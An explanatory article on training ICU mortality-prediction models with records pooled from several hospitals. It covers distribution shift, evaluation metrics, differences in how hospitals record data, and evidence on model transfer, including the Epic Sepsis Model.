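# Training health-record models on several hospitals: why added data can lower overall accuracy and help some patient groups while harming others

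## What do these models predict, and what is out-of-distribution training data?

A hospital with 1,500 intensive-care records can use them to train a model that predicts which future patients are likely to die. These electronic health records (EHRs) contain the measurements, tests, treatments and diagnoses that hospitals record for care and billing. Prediction models generally improve with more training data, and one hospital rarely has much, so it is common to pool records from several hospitals. But other hospitals treat different patients and record information differently, so a model trained on the pooled data can be worse for the original hospital.

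*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studies when adding another hospital's records raises or lowers a model's performance. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) examines the same question for subgroups, meaning patients who share a recorded attribute (here mostly race or ethnicity). The target hospital is the one that will use the model, and its patients supply the test data. An added hospital is another hospital whose records go into the training set. Data addition means training on records from the target hospital and one or more added hospitals. Direct transfer means using a model at a hospital that contributed no training data.

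### The prediction task

Shen and colleagues took their main task from *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (2023), a software framework for building comparable prediction experiments from public intensive-care databases. At the end of a patient's first 24 hours in the intensive care unit (ICU), the model estimates whether the patient will die before leaving the unit. This task is usually called 24-hour mortality prediction, but the 24 hours are the observation period, and the death may come days later. The benchmark excludes stays shorter than 30 hours because there is almost nothing left to predict when a patient dies or leaves just after the first day.

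Each row of the training data describes one ICU stay. It contains features, which are the facts available when the prediction is made. The benchmark uses 52, such as age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. Each row also has a label, which is 1 if the patient died in the ICU and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs fit these labels as closely as possible. For a new patient, whose label is still unknown, the model returns a risk score between 0 and 1.

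Both studies compare three types of model. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient-boosted trees (the studies use a version called LightGBM) add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. A recurrent neural network, here a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, processes a patient's measurements in time order and carries a running summary from one step to the next.

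Intensive care has long used predictions of this kind. Hospitals use the APACHE IV scoring system, a logistic regression on data from the first 24 hours, to compare their death rates after allowing for how sick their patients were. Its scores are included in the eICU Collaborative Research Database, the main data source for both studies. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The records come from a remote-monitoring service that the equipment maker Philips runs for ICUs. Patients died in the unit in about 5.4% of the stays.

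Every stay in eICU has a hospital number, so researchers can treat each hospital as a separate source, training a model on one and testing it on another.

### What makes training data out-of-distribution

Statisticians treat a hospital's records as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is a patient's features and y is the label. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model will be used on. In this setting, out-of-distribution training data are records from other hospitals, drawn from a different p(x, y) than that of the target hospital, where the model will be used.

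The distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x), where p(x) is how common each kind of patient is and p(y | x) is how likely a patient of that kind is to die. It also splits into the overall death rate, p(y), and the features of those who die and those who survive, p(x | y). Each of the three standard kinds of shift is a change in one of these factors.

**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. The mix of patients differs, but patients with the same features have the same risk everywhere. Tan and colleagues count 1,352 Black patients among 2,580 at eICU hospital 443, and 42 among 2,529 at hospital 199. A model trained only at hospital 199 therefore has almost no examples of Black patients. If the same blood pressure and kidney values carry the same risk at both hospitals, the relation the model learned still holds, though its estimates will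 be less reliable for kinds of patient that were rare in training.

**Label shift** is a change in the base rate p(y), the share of patients who have the outcome, while p(x | y) stays the same. Shen and colleagues report that 1.9% of patients die at hospital 73, against 5–10% at the other hospitals in their study. A model trained where 8% die will tend to overestimate risk for hospital 73's patients, even if it ranks them correctly. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues found a wider gap between whole databases, with ICU mortality of 5.5% in eICU and 15.8% in a Dutch database under the same inclusion rules.

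**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), so that the same record means something different in another hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One hospital may require staff to order a fixed set of tests whenever they suspect infection. A model trained there can do well just by looking for those orders, without learning anything about the biology. If a second hospital orders the same tests for every new patient, the feature "test ordered" appears in both hospitals' records but carries no information about sepsis at the second.

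Real hospitals differ in all three ways, and the categories overlap. If hospital 73 admits healthier patients, then both p(x) and p(y) differ from those elsewhere, and the death rate alone doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. The distinction still matters for pooling. Under pure covariate shift, risk depends on the features in the same way at both hospitals, so the added records can make predictions worse only if the model is too simple to fit all the patients at once. Under concept shift, patients with the same features have different risks at the two hospitals, so no single prediction is right for both.

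### How researchers score the models

The main score for overall performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Among all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the AUC is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. A test set of 400 patients with 22 deaths has 22 × 378 = 8,316 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 means the model ordered about 6,650 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

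Because the AUC compares patients who die with patients who survive, it does not automatically rise or fall with the number of deaths, which is partly why Rockenschaub and colleagues chose it. But it gets noisy when there are few deaths. At hospital 73, a test set of 400 patients would contain about eight deaths, so moving one of them from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.125. Repeating the experiment with different splits of the data, as both studies do, reduces this noise but does not remove it.

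To measure accuracy, the researchers pick a cut-off t, count every patient with a risk score of at least t as a predicted death, and report the share of patients classified correctly. When deaths are rare, a useless model can have high accuracy. At hospital 73, a rule that predicts survival for everyone is 98.1% accurate but identifies none of the deaths. Its AUC is 0.5 (counting ties as half) because it gives every patient the same score.

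A better model can have lower accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 400 test patients die. A model that predicts no deaths is 95% accurate. A model that flags 40 patients and catches 12 of the 20 deaths makes 28 false alarms and misses 8 deaths, for 36 errors and 91% accuracy. Most doctors would prefer the second model. So if accuracy rises after adding data, the model may be better at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive, or it may only be flagging fewer patients.

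Calibration is separate from both. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. Halving every risk score leaves the AUC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order, but a calibrated model would then underestimate risk by half. In practice, models that Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on several databases frequently overestimated risk in a new one.

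For subgroups, Shen and colleagues use two measures based on accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any subgroup, and disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup accuracies. They preferred accuracy, at one cut-off chosen on separate validation data, because AUC comparisons between subgroups can be unstable. In a hypothetical test set with 300 White patients classified at 95% accuracy, 80 Black patients at 90% and 20 others at 80%, overall accuracy is a little over 93%, worst-group accuracy is 80% and disparity is 15 points. Classifying one more or one fewer patient correctly in the group of 20 would change worst-group accuracy by five points.

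Base rates also affect the disparity. If 4% of one group die and 10% of another, a model that predicts nobody will die is 96% accurate for the first group and 90% accurate for the second, a six-point disparity even though it makes the same prediction for everyone. Tan and colleagues address this with a measure they call mean discrepancy, the gap between the share of a group that the model predicts positive and the share that is positive. If 4 patients in a group of 50 die and the model flags 7, the mean discrepancy is 3/50, or 6 percentage points. The measure shows whether the model flagged too many or too few people, but not whether it flagged the right ones.

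### The data and design of the two studies

Both studies use the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 patient stays. Tan and colleagues' counts range from 2,107 stays at hospital 167 to 4,320 at hospital 73. The studies have similar designs but differ in size and in what they mainly measure.

| | Shen and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training records from the target hospital | 1,500 | 1,000 |
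| Training records from each added hospital | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Test records from the target hospital | 400 | 400 |
| Main measure | AUC over all patients | Accuracy by race or ethnicity |
| Outcome in the MIMIC-IV experiments | Readmission | Death in hospital |

Shen and colleagues first measured direct transfer by training a model on one hospital, testing it on another, and subtracting the AUC of a model trained on the test hospital's own records. The 12 hospitals gave 132 ordered pairs. They then measured data addition in the same way, comparing a model trained on the test hospital and one added hospital with a model trained on the test hospital alone. They did not fill in missing values, to preserve differences in what hospitals record. They ran each experiment five times with five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data, checking on the remaining fifth, and rotating),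 and trained more than 28,000 models for the main results. One appendix table lists the eICU outcome as readmission, but the main text describes mortality throughout, and the death rates it reports only make sense for that task.

Adding 1,000 records from another hospital to 1,000 from the target hospital changes both the amount of data and its source. Tan and colleagues therefore also train a control model on 2,000 records from the target hospital to measure the effect of more data from the same source. In another experiment, they add records from only one subgroup at the other hospital, up to 1,000, though most subgroups have far fewer.

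Small subgroups limit what either study can show. Hospital 199 has 42 Black patients among its 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven, and a single changed prediction would shift that group's accuracy by about 14 points. Tan and colleagues also report AUC for each subgroup, but they leave the value blank when a subgroup's patients in a split all survived or all died, because AUC is calculated by comparing patients who died with patients who survived.

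Both teams also checked their results on a second database, MIMIC-IV. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, built it from the records of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *M3*, a paper on querying clinical databases through language models, reports that it covers 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 ICU stays. Because the data come from only one hospital, both teams used admission type in place of hospital. Shen and colleagues start with urgent admissions and add emergency ones. Tan and colleagues treat elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources.

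Admission type is an imperfect stand-in for hospital. Elective surgery patients and emergency patients differ enough to produce plenty of covariate and label shift. But the same hospital keeps all the records, so differences in record-keeping, a likely cause of concept shift, should be much smaller than between two hospitals. The groups also differ greatly in size. Tan and colleagues have 21,669 emergency admissions and only 746 urgent ones, fewer than the 1,400 training and test records that their eICU design takes from each target hospital.

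## How do the records of two hospitals come to differ?

Two hospitals' records can differ because the hospitals treat different people, or because their staff would write down different things about the same person. The data alone often don't show which is the cause.

### Different patients

At the 12 eICU hospitals in the two central studies, the share of Black patients ranges from about 1% to 53%. Shen and colleagues found that the death rate among men ranges from 1.6% to 9.8%. Much of this variation probably reflects who lives nearby and what each hospital specialises in, but admission policy matters too. A hospital with plenty of intensive-care beds can admit patients for a night's observation after surgery, and few of these patients will die, while a hospital with few beds has to reserve them for the sickest.

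The records of two hospitals can differ because the hospitals' populations differ in who gets access to care. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a population-level shift. Some research databases also include only certain patients. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) combines nine intensive-care databases from three continents. One, from Zigong in China, contains only patients with a suspected infection, and another comes from a children's hospital.

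A hospital's death rate also depends on where it sends dying patients. The eICU label counts only deaths in the intensive care unit, so a hospital that moves dying patients to a hospice or an ordinary ward will have a lower rate than one that keeps them in the unit.

### One blood test, from order to database

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A creatinine value enters the record only if a doctor orders the test or a hospital policy requires it, and hospitals differ in how often they test.

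According to the documentation for MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital's data, a member of staff takes the blood, the tube gets a time stamp, and the laboratory returns a result within 4 to 12 hours. A sample taken 22 hours after admission may have no result until hour 26 or later, so whether it counts towards the first 24 hours depends on which time the researchers use. MIMIC-IV stores both the sample time and the result time. If researchers use the sample time, the model gets some results that the doctor would not yet have had, and how many depends on the speed of the laboratory.

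Hospitals can also record the same test in different units. US laboratories usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and many European ones in micromoles per litre, so a value of 1.0 in a US record would be about 88 in a European one. The documentation for the eICU database, published by MIT's Lab for Computational Physiology, lists two unit fields for each result, one from the monitoring system and one from the hospital's interface.

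Hospitals also have their own names for tests. Pollard and colleagues describe how eICU maps local names to 158 standard ones and puts tests outside the standard interface in a separate table. In PhysioNet's *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo 2.0*, one row of that table is named "Creatinine w Est GFR" and has the value 51. That is far too high for creatinine in the usual US unit, so it is probably the estimated filtration rate, a different measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine. Other rows hold limits instead of numbers, such as ">1000" for vitamin B12. A program that keeps only numbers would treat that very high result as missing. The Boston data needed similar work. According to MIMIC's *d labitems* page, the codes that link its tests to a standard naming system were often added later, and some tests may have none.

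Hospitals can also differ in how they record vital signs and drugs. *Curation of an intensive care research dataset from routinely collected patient data* describes a British hospital whose system stores some bedside-monitor readings only after a nurse confirms that they are representative. *Critical Care Database Comprising Patients With Infection* reports that drug times in the Zigong data are prescription times, which may differ from when patients received the drugs.

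### Missing values and clinical presence shift

Most tests are missing from some patients' records. *ImputEHR*, a paper about filling gaps in MIMIC-III, reports missing rates of up to 90% for some laboratory tests.

A blank can mean that nobody did the test or that the result never reached the database. According to an eICU notebook copied on notebook.community, a missing platelet count probably means that nobody measured it, because hospitals routinely send those results to the system. A missing result for a rare test, such as the level of the drug lidocaine, may mean only that the hospital's laboratory does not send it. Drug infusions are a bigger problem. Pollard and colleagues report that 152 of the 208 hospitals have infusion data. At the other 56, a blank doesn't show whether the patient was on drugs to maintain blood pressure, which is one of the clearest signs of severe illness.

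Even when a blank does mean "not tested", it is informative, because doctors tend to test the patients who worry them. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. At each, 60 of the 200 severely ill patients die, as do 20 of the other 800. The test measures lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors at hospital A order it for 180 of the severely ill patients and 80 of the others. Hospital B tests 90% of both groups and misses the rest by chance.

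| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 260 patients, 56 deaths (22%) | 900 patients, 72 deaths (8%) |
| Not tested | 740 patients, 24 deaths (3%) | 100 patients, 8 deaths (8%) |

The patients at hospitals A and B are equally ill, but at A a missing lactate result is a good sign. A model trained at A could learn to predict a risk of about 3% for untested patients, which would be far too low at B.

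In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) use "clinical presence" for the process of contact between patients and staff that determines what the record contains and when. They separate a patient's underlying measurements, X, from the values that reach the record, X*, and track which tests staff carried out, O, and the time since the last observation, E. In a clinical presence shift, only the distribution of O and E changes. The distribution of X stays the same, and so does the risk of the outcome, Y, given X, O and E. Although the patients are the same, the change in O and E alters both the distribution of X* (covariate shift) and p(Y | X*), the relation a model learns (concept shift).

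One study used MIMIC-III records of 31,692 adults, with 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours after admission, to compare people admitted between Friday 8 pm and Sunday 8 pm with everyone else. Among patients who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests than similar patients admitted on weekdays. The same number of tests can therefore indicate a different level of risk on a Saturday than on a Tuesday.

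Modellers often respond by discarding the testing pattern, because they expect it to change from place to place. Jeanselme and colleagues found that ignoring it made predictions worse, including when they trained a model on weekday patients and applied it to weekend patients. I expect keeping the pattern to help less across hospitals, since weekday and weekend staff in one Boston hospital share a laboratory, software and most of their habits.

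### Different definitions of the outcome

The label can also differ. In 2016, doctors changed the definition of sepsis from one based on inflammation (Sepsis-2) to one based on failing organs (Sepsis-3). Butler and colleagues cite this as an example of a definition-level shift, which changes a record's meaning rather than its quality.

Researchers often try to avoid the problem by working out the label themselves. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) applied one Sepsis-3 rule to three databases. The rule identified sepsis from organ failure together with signs that doctors suspected an infection, namely antibiotics and a culture of a body fluid. The researchers caution that the evidence for a suspected infection may still differ between databases. This is a concern in eICU, where staff enter microbiology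 results by hand and the table is empty for many hospitals, so a rule that required a recorded culture would find almost no sepsis there.

Even a physical procedure can be hard to count from hospital records. *The Connected Intensive Care Unit Patient*, a study of eICU, found 8,565 patients with a treatment record for a breathing tube, but only 1,004 with separate records of its insertion and removal. Death is much harder to record incorrectly, which is a good reason for both central studies to use it.

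### Race as a recorded field

Tan and colleagues describe the race field as self-reported, but many intensive-care patients are too ill to answer questions, so relatives or staff may have supplied some of the entries.

The category "Other" covers 421 of the 2,107 patients at hospital 167, or 20%. At the other 11 hospitals it covers between 2% and 8%. Hospital 167 may serve a different population. It may also have a different list of options on its admission form, or staff who choose "Other" when nobody has asked the patient.

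The remaining counts give some reason to suspect that the two hospitals record race differently. For eICU, Tan and colleagues list Asian, Black, Other and White patients. These four groups add up to the full total at hospital 167, but at hospital 264 they leave out 88 of 3,745 patients, more than the 64 listed as "Other". Perhaps one hospital leaves the field blank where the other enters "Other". Tan and colleagues also list no separate Hispanic group for eICU, although they do for MIMIC-IV, so Hispanic patients could be under "Other", under "White" or in none of the groups.

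Use of the label "Other" also varies within a single hospital. In MIMIC-IV, it covers about 14% of elective and emergency admissions but 43% of urgent ones (318 of 746). This gap seems more likely to come from differences in how staff collect the information than from differences between the patients.

Researchers sometimes make the category broader still. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) uses an "Other race/ethnicity" group for eICU and MIMIC-III, and lists the smaller groups inside it in an appendix. Hospital 199 has just 48 "Other" patients, and adding the 421 from hospital 167 makes sense only if the label covers similar people at both hospitals.

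### How large are the differences?

Tranchellini and colleagues measured how much the features differ between eICU, MIMIC-IV and HiRID, a database from one Swiss hospital. The three databases contain 216,536 stays in total. After converting the data to common names and units, the team compared 48 features that change during a stay: 7 vital signs, 39 laboratory tests, urine output and the oxygen level in the air a patient breathes. They calculated the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of every feature for each stay, giving 192 quantities to compare for each pair of databases.

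They compared each quantity with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible cut-off, the test computes the share of each database's values below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. With 192 tests, about two p-values would fall below 0.01 by chance alone, so the team applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

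They also calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. They counted 0.5 to 0.8 as a medium difference and anything above 0.8 as a large one.

| Databases | Features that differ significantly on all four statistics | Features with a medium or large difference |
|---|---|---|
| HiRID and MIMIC-IV | 18 | 18 |
| HiRID and eICU | 19 | 16 |
| MIMIC-IV and eICU | 29 | 7 |

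The two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, have the largest number of statistically significant differences but the fewest sizeable ones. Sample size probably explains much of this. With 123,413 stays in eICU and 63,425 in MIMIC-IV, a gap of about 0.8 percentage points is enough for p < 0.01 before the correction, if every stay has the measurement. With 1,500 patients from each of two hospitals, the gap would have to be about 6 points. If the average heart rates in MIMIC-IV and eICU were 85 and 87, with a standard deviation of 18, the difference would be highly significant, but Cohen's d would be only 0.11. So the 29 significant differences are not evidence that the two databases are especially unlike each other, and I would put more weight on the last column.

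*dashi*, a software library for detecting such shifts (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which does not automatically grow with the sample size. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It is about 0.58 in the lactate example, where hospital A tests 26% of patients and hospital B tests 90%.

Some of the differences that Tranchellini and colleagues found seem to come from how the data were recorded. Values for band neutrophils, immature white blood cells that can signal infection, ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, so a reading of 9 would be near the bottom of the first range but near the top of the second. The team suspects that laboratories report these cells differently, perhaps as a share of white cells in one place and as a count in another.

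The comparison has two limits as a guide to pooling. It covers the features but not their relation to sepsis, so it can't detect concept shift. eICU also combines data from 208 hospitals, so its averages don't show how individual hospitals differ.

### The same difference can have different causes

Butler and colleagues argue that statistical comparisons like these are not enough to choose a remedy. In their invented example, a sepsis model works well at the hospital that built it but badly at a second hospital, where the input data are distributed differently. Researchers try importance weighting, which gives more influence to training patients who resemble those at the second hospital. It hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

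Suppose the average recorded creatinine value is 20% higher at the added hospital. If its patients have more kidney disease, the records are accurate and may be valuable, and weighting could correct for the different mix of patients. If its laboratory's instrument reads high, the values need rescaling, but rescaling accurate values would erase real illness from the data. It is also possible that doctors there order the test only when they suspect kidney trouble. Then each value is correct and the average is high because of who got tested, so any correction has to account for how doctors order the test.

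Treatment records can mislead a model in the same way. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. If the model is trained at a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, it would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs, where a prescription is a much weaker sign of approaching severe dementia.

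Butler and colleagues propose drawing a causal graph before training. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a special node stands for the hospital or period, with an arrow to every variable whose behaviour changes between settings. In the dementia case, that node points to the prescription, marking the prescription as a feature to treat with care. Unlike a statistical comparison, the graph lets clinicians spot the problem before anyone has data from the second clinic. But drawing it requires knowing how each hospital works, and Butler and colleagues accept that real graphs are often incomplete or wrong.

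Researchers using eICU can measure how far the records of hospital 73 differ from those of hospital 443, but they mostly can't find out why. The publishers removed the hospitals' identities to protect privacy, so researchers can't contact the laboratories to ask. The dataset has only survey information on each hospital's region, teaching status and number of beds, and the bed count is missing for a fifth of the hospitals.

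## How much does a model lose when it moves to another hospital?

Direct transfer is the simplest way to measure how much performance a model loses because of these differences. Some researchers compare the transferred model's score with its score at the hospital that supplied the training data, while others compare it with the score of a model trained on the new hospital's own records.

A model's performance at a new hospital can be compared with its performance where it was trained or with that of a model trained locally, and the two comparisons can disagree. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU that had an AUC of 0.741 on other eICU patients and 0.764 in MIMIC-IV, so it seems to have lost nothing. But a model trained on MIMIC-IV had an AUC of 0.816 there. Sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, so the eICU model's AUC rose even though it was 0.052 below the local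 model's. A hospital deciding whether to adopt an outside model needs the comparison with a local model, which it can only make if it has enough records to train one.

### Transfers between ten US hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested direct transfer between the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays in their cohort. Their logistic regressions predicted death in hospital from 14 features: age, whether the patient came for elective surgery, and the worst first-day values of 12 physiological measurements. To keep sample size from affecting the results, they used 1,631 stays per hospital, the number available at the smallest hospital. They held back a tenth of each training sample to measure how well the model worked at the hospital where it was trained, and repeated the experiment on 100 random subsamples.

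The median AUC at the test hospital was 0.801, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.777 and 0.832. The median change from the AUC at the training hospital was a loss of 0.018. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032, so models scored higher at the test hospital in more than a quarter of the transfers. Chance explains part of this spread, because the score at the training hospital came from only 163 patients, of whom perhaps 6 to 15 died.

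The predicted risks were also less reliable after transfer. To measure this, Singh and colleagues used the calibration slope. They converted each predicted risk p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted the line

log odds of the actual risk = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk.

The slope, b, equals 1 when the predictions are spread out by the right amount. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. The median slope at the test hospital was 0.853. At that slope, if a is zero, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% has an actual risk of about 77%, and one with a predicted risk of 2% has an actual risk of about 3.5%. A quarter of the transfers had slopes below 0.725. At 0.725, again with a at zero, a patient with a predicted risk of 2% has an actual risk of about 5.6%.

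The models were probably already somewhat overfitted at home, because the median fall in slope between home and away was 0.074, about half of the shortfall from 1. A slope of 1 also doesn't guarantee good calibration. If a model predicts twice the true odds of dying for every patient, the slope b is still 1 and the error appears only in the intercept a.

### Missed deaths by race

Singh and colleagues also compared false negative rates between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients (the minority group) and everyone else (the majority group). The false negative rate is the share of patients who died whom the model had classified as likely survivors. They set the cut-off at the test hospital's death rate and did not use race as an input to the models. The median gap between the groups was 9.2 percentage points, with quartiles of 4.6 and 16.8. The model missed more deaths in the minority group in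 some transfers and more in the majority group in others.

These gaps did not follow the same pattern as the AUC and the calibration slope. A model could transfer with a good AUC and a large racial gap, or with a poor AUC and a small gap. Singh and colleagues conclude that hospitals should check fairness separately because the standard measures do not reveal it. This makes sense, since the AUC combines all patients and depends mostly on the larger group.

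The size of the gap is less certain, because few minority patients died at each hospital. If 6% of 1,631 test patients die and a fifth of those deaths are in the minority group, there are about 20 minority deaths and 78 others. Even if the model misses 30% of deaths in both groups, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 8 points. Hospital 338 had only 74 minority patients, so one or two deaths could have changed its result completely. Noise would also help explain why the gaps did not follow the AUC.

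Singh and colleagues also found some evidence of a real cause. They ran an algorithm that uses statistical dependences between variables to infer which influence others. It linked race directly to nine clinical features, four of which also varied directly with the hospital. For example, if the typical blood pressure of Black patients differs between two hospitals, a model fitted at the first may suit Black patients at the second less well. But the algorithm can't show whether such differences come from the patients' health, their treatment or the way staff measured them.

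### Why another hospital's model can be better

Shen and colleagues found that a transferred model was usually worse than a local one. At hospital 73, however, a logistic regression trained on records from hospital 199 had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own records. At hospital 338, training on records from hospital 199 gave an AUC 0.04 lower than training on local records. The three types of model tended to gain or lose AUC at the same pairs of hospitals.

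The gain probably occurs because hospital 73 has few deaths to learn from. Its 1,500 training records contain about 28, compared with 75 to 150 at the other hospitals.

Suppose a fifth of patients have some warning sign, which raises the log odds of death by 1.0 at hospital 73 and by 1.2 at another hospital, where 8% of patients die. An estimate of the effect at hospital 73 based on its own 28 deaths would have a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.39, all from chance. An estimate based on the other hospital's 120 deaths would have a chance error of about 0.20 and a bias of 0.20 because the hospitals differ, for a total error of √(0.20² + 0.20²), or about 0.28. The outside estimate is therefore closer on average despite its bias. If hospital 73 had ten times as many records, the error of its own estimate would fall to about 0.12, and that estimate would be better.

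Results from Singh and colleagues fit this explanation. Models trained at hospital 73 lost a median of 0.087 in AUC when tested at other hospitals, nearly five times the loss across all transfers. However, part of that loss may arise only because hospital 73's own patients were easy to rank by risk.

The 0.06 is uncertain, because how the model ranks a single death in hospital 73's small test set can change the AUC by more than that. A higher AUC also doesn't mean the predicted risks were accurate.

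In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) studied how the amount of local data affects predictions of death, length of stay and readmission, using records from a university hospital in Dresden and from MIMIC-IV. Locally trained models generally performed better than outside models once there were enough local records, and outside models helped when there were few or none. Simpler models lost less performance when moved between hospitals and needed fewer local records to do well.

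### Training on several databases at once

A developer could also train on many hospitals, hoping that patterns found at all of them will hold at the next. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested this with four databases: eICU, MIMIC-IV, HiRID from Switzerland, and AUMCdb from one hospital in Amsterdam. They trained neural networks on each database alone, and then on three together, testing on the fourth. The table shows the AUC for predicting death in the ICU with a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

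| Tested on | Trained on the same database | Worst other database | Best other database | Three other databases together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.839 | 0.753 (HiRID) | 0.825 (eICU) | 0.827 |
| HiRID | 0.859 | 0.746 (AUMCdb) | 0.808 (MIMIC-IV) | 0.785 |
| eICU | 0.856 | 0.730 (HiRID) | 0.821 (MIMIC-IV) | 0.828 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.869 | 0.756 (HiRID) | 0.848 (eICU) | 0.839 |

In all 12 transfers from a single database, the model did worse than a local one. The losses ranged from 0.014 to 0.126, with a median of about 0.07. The local models had far more deaths to learn from than hospital 73 had. Even HiRID, the database with the fewest, recorded 1,097. The databases also differ more than US hospitals are likely to. For example, surgical patients make up 72% of admissions in AUMCdb and 19% in eICU.

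The losses could be larger for other outcomes. A model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, had an AUC of 0.885 in AUMCdb and 0.675 in eICU. The share of patients recorded as having kidney injury ranged from 18.6% in AUMCdb to 41.7% in MIMIC-IV, and Rockenschaub and colleagues could not tell how much of this variation came from the patients and how much from the records.

On average, training on several databases performs about as well as training on the best single one, but the result varies by task. With the recurrent network, the combined model beat the best single source on all four databases for sepsis, on two for death and on none for kidney injury. It never matched a model trained on the test database's own records. Combining is still the safer choice for a hospital with no data, because the hospital can't know which single source would suit it best. The hospital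 would probably need to recalibrate the model, since the combined models often overestimated risk.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to help models transfer, such as penalising a model for doing better on one training database than on another. None was consistently better than ordinary training. One method, VREx, raised the AUC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in the other three databases.

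Models transfer better when their training data include many hospitals. Singh and colleagues grouped the eICU hospitals into four US regions and trained on 5,000 stays from one region at a time. AUC fell by a median of only 0.001 when models moved to another region, and the median calibration slope was 0.968. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with 208 hospitals in eICU, almost any test hospital has a similar one in the training data. The larger samples must also have helped, so it is unclear how much the variety of hospitals contributed.

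When models moved between regions, the median racial gap in false negative rates fell to 4.0 percentage points. Singh and colleagues treat this as a persistent disparity, but by the earlier calculation, chance alone would give a gap of 4 to 5 points with 5,000 test patients. Their largest example is a model trained in the Northeast and tested in the West, whose false negative rate for deaths was 8 points higher among minority patients (95% interval −4 to 20).

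### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of this kind of failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a leading supplier of EHR software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, using data from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUC of 0.63. At the cut-off they used, it detected a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

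Later studies found much the same. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and more than 920,000 patients, and estimated an AUC of 0.65. In one network of nine hospitals, AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest were at the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions, and the two highest were at hospitals with less than 5%. Perhaps patients without sepsis were sicker at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, and so harder to tell apart from those with it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a wider range for earlier validations, from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

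These comparisons are between Epic's figures and results from other hospitals, so they mix the loss from transfer with differences in patients and in the definition of sepsis. They show that hospitals could not rely on the advertised AUC, but they don't show how much better a local model would have been.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same encounters. But all four systems had tuned the new version before using it, so the study didn't test direct transfer and can't separate the effect of tuning from that of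 the new design.

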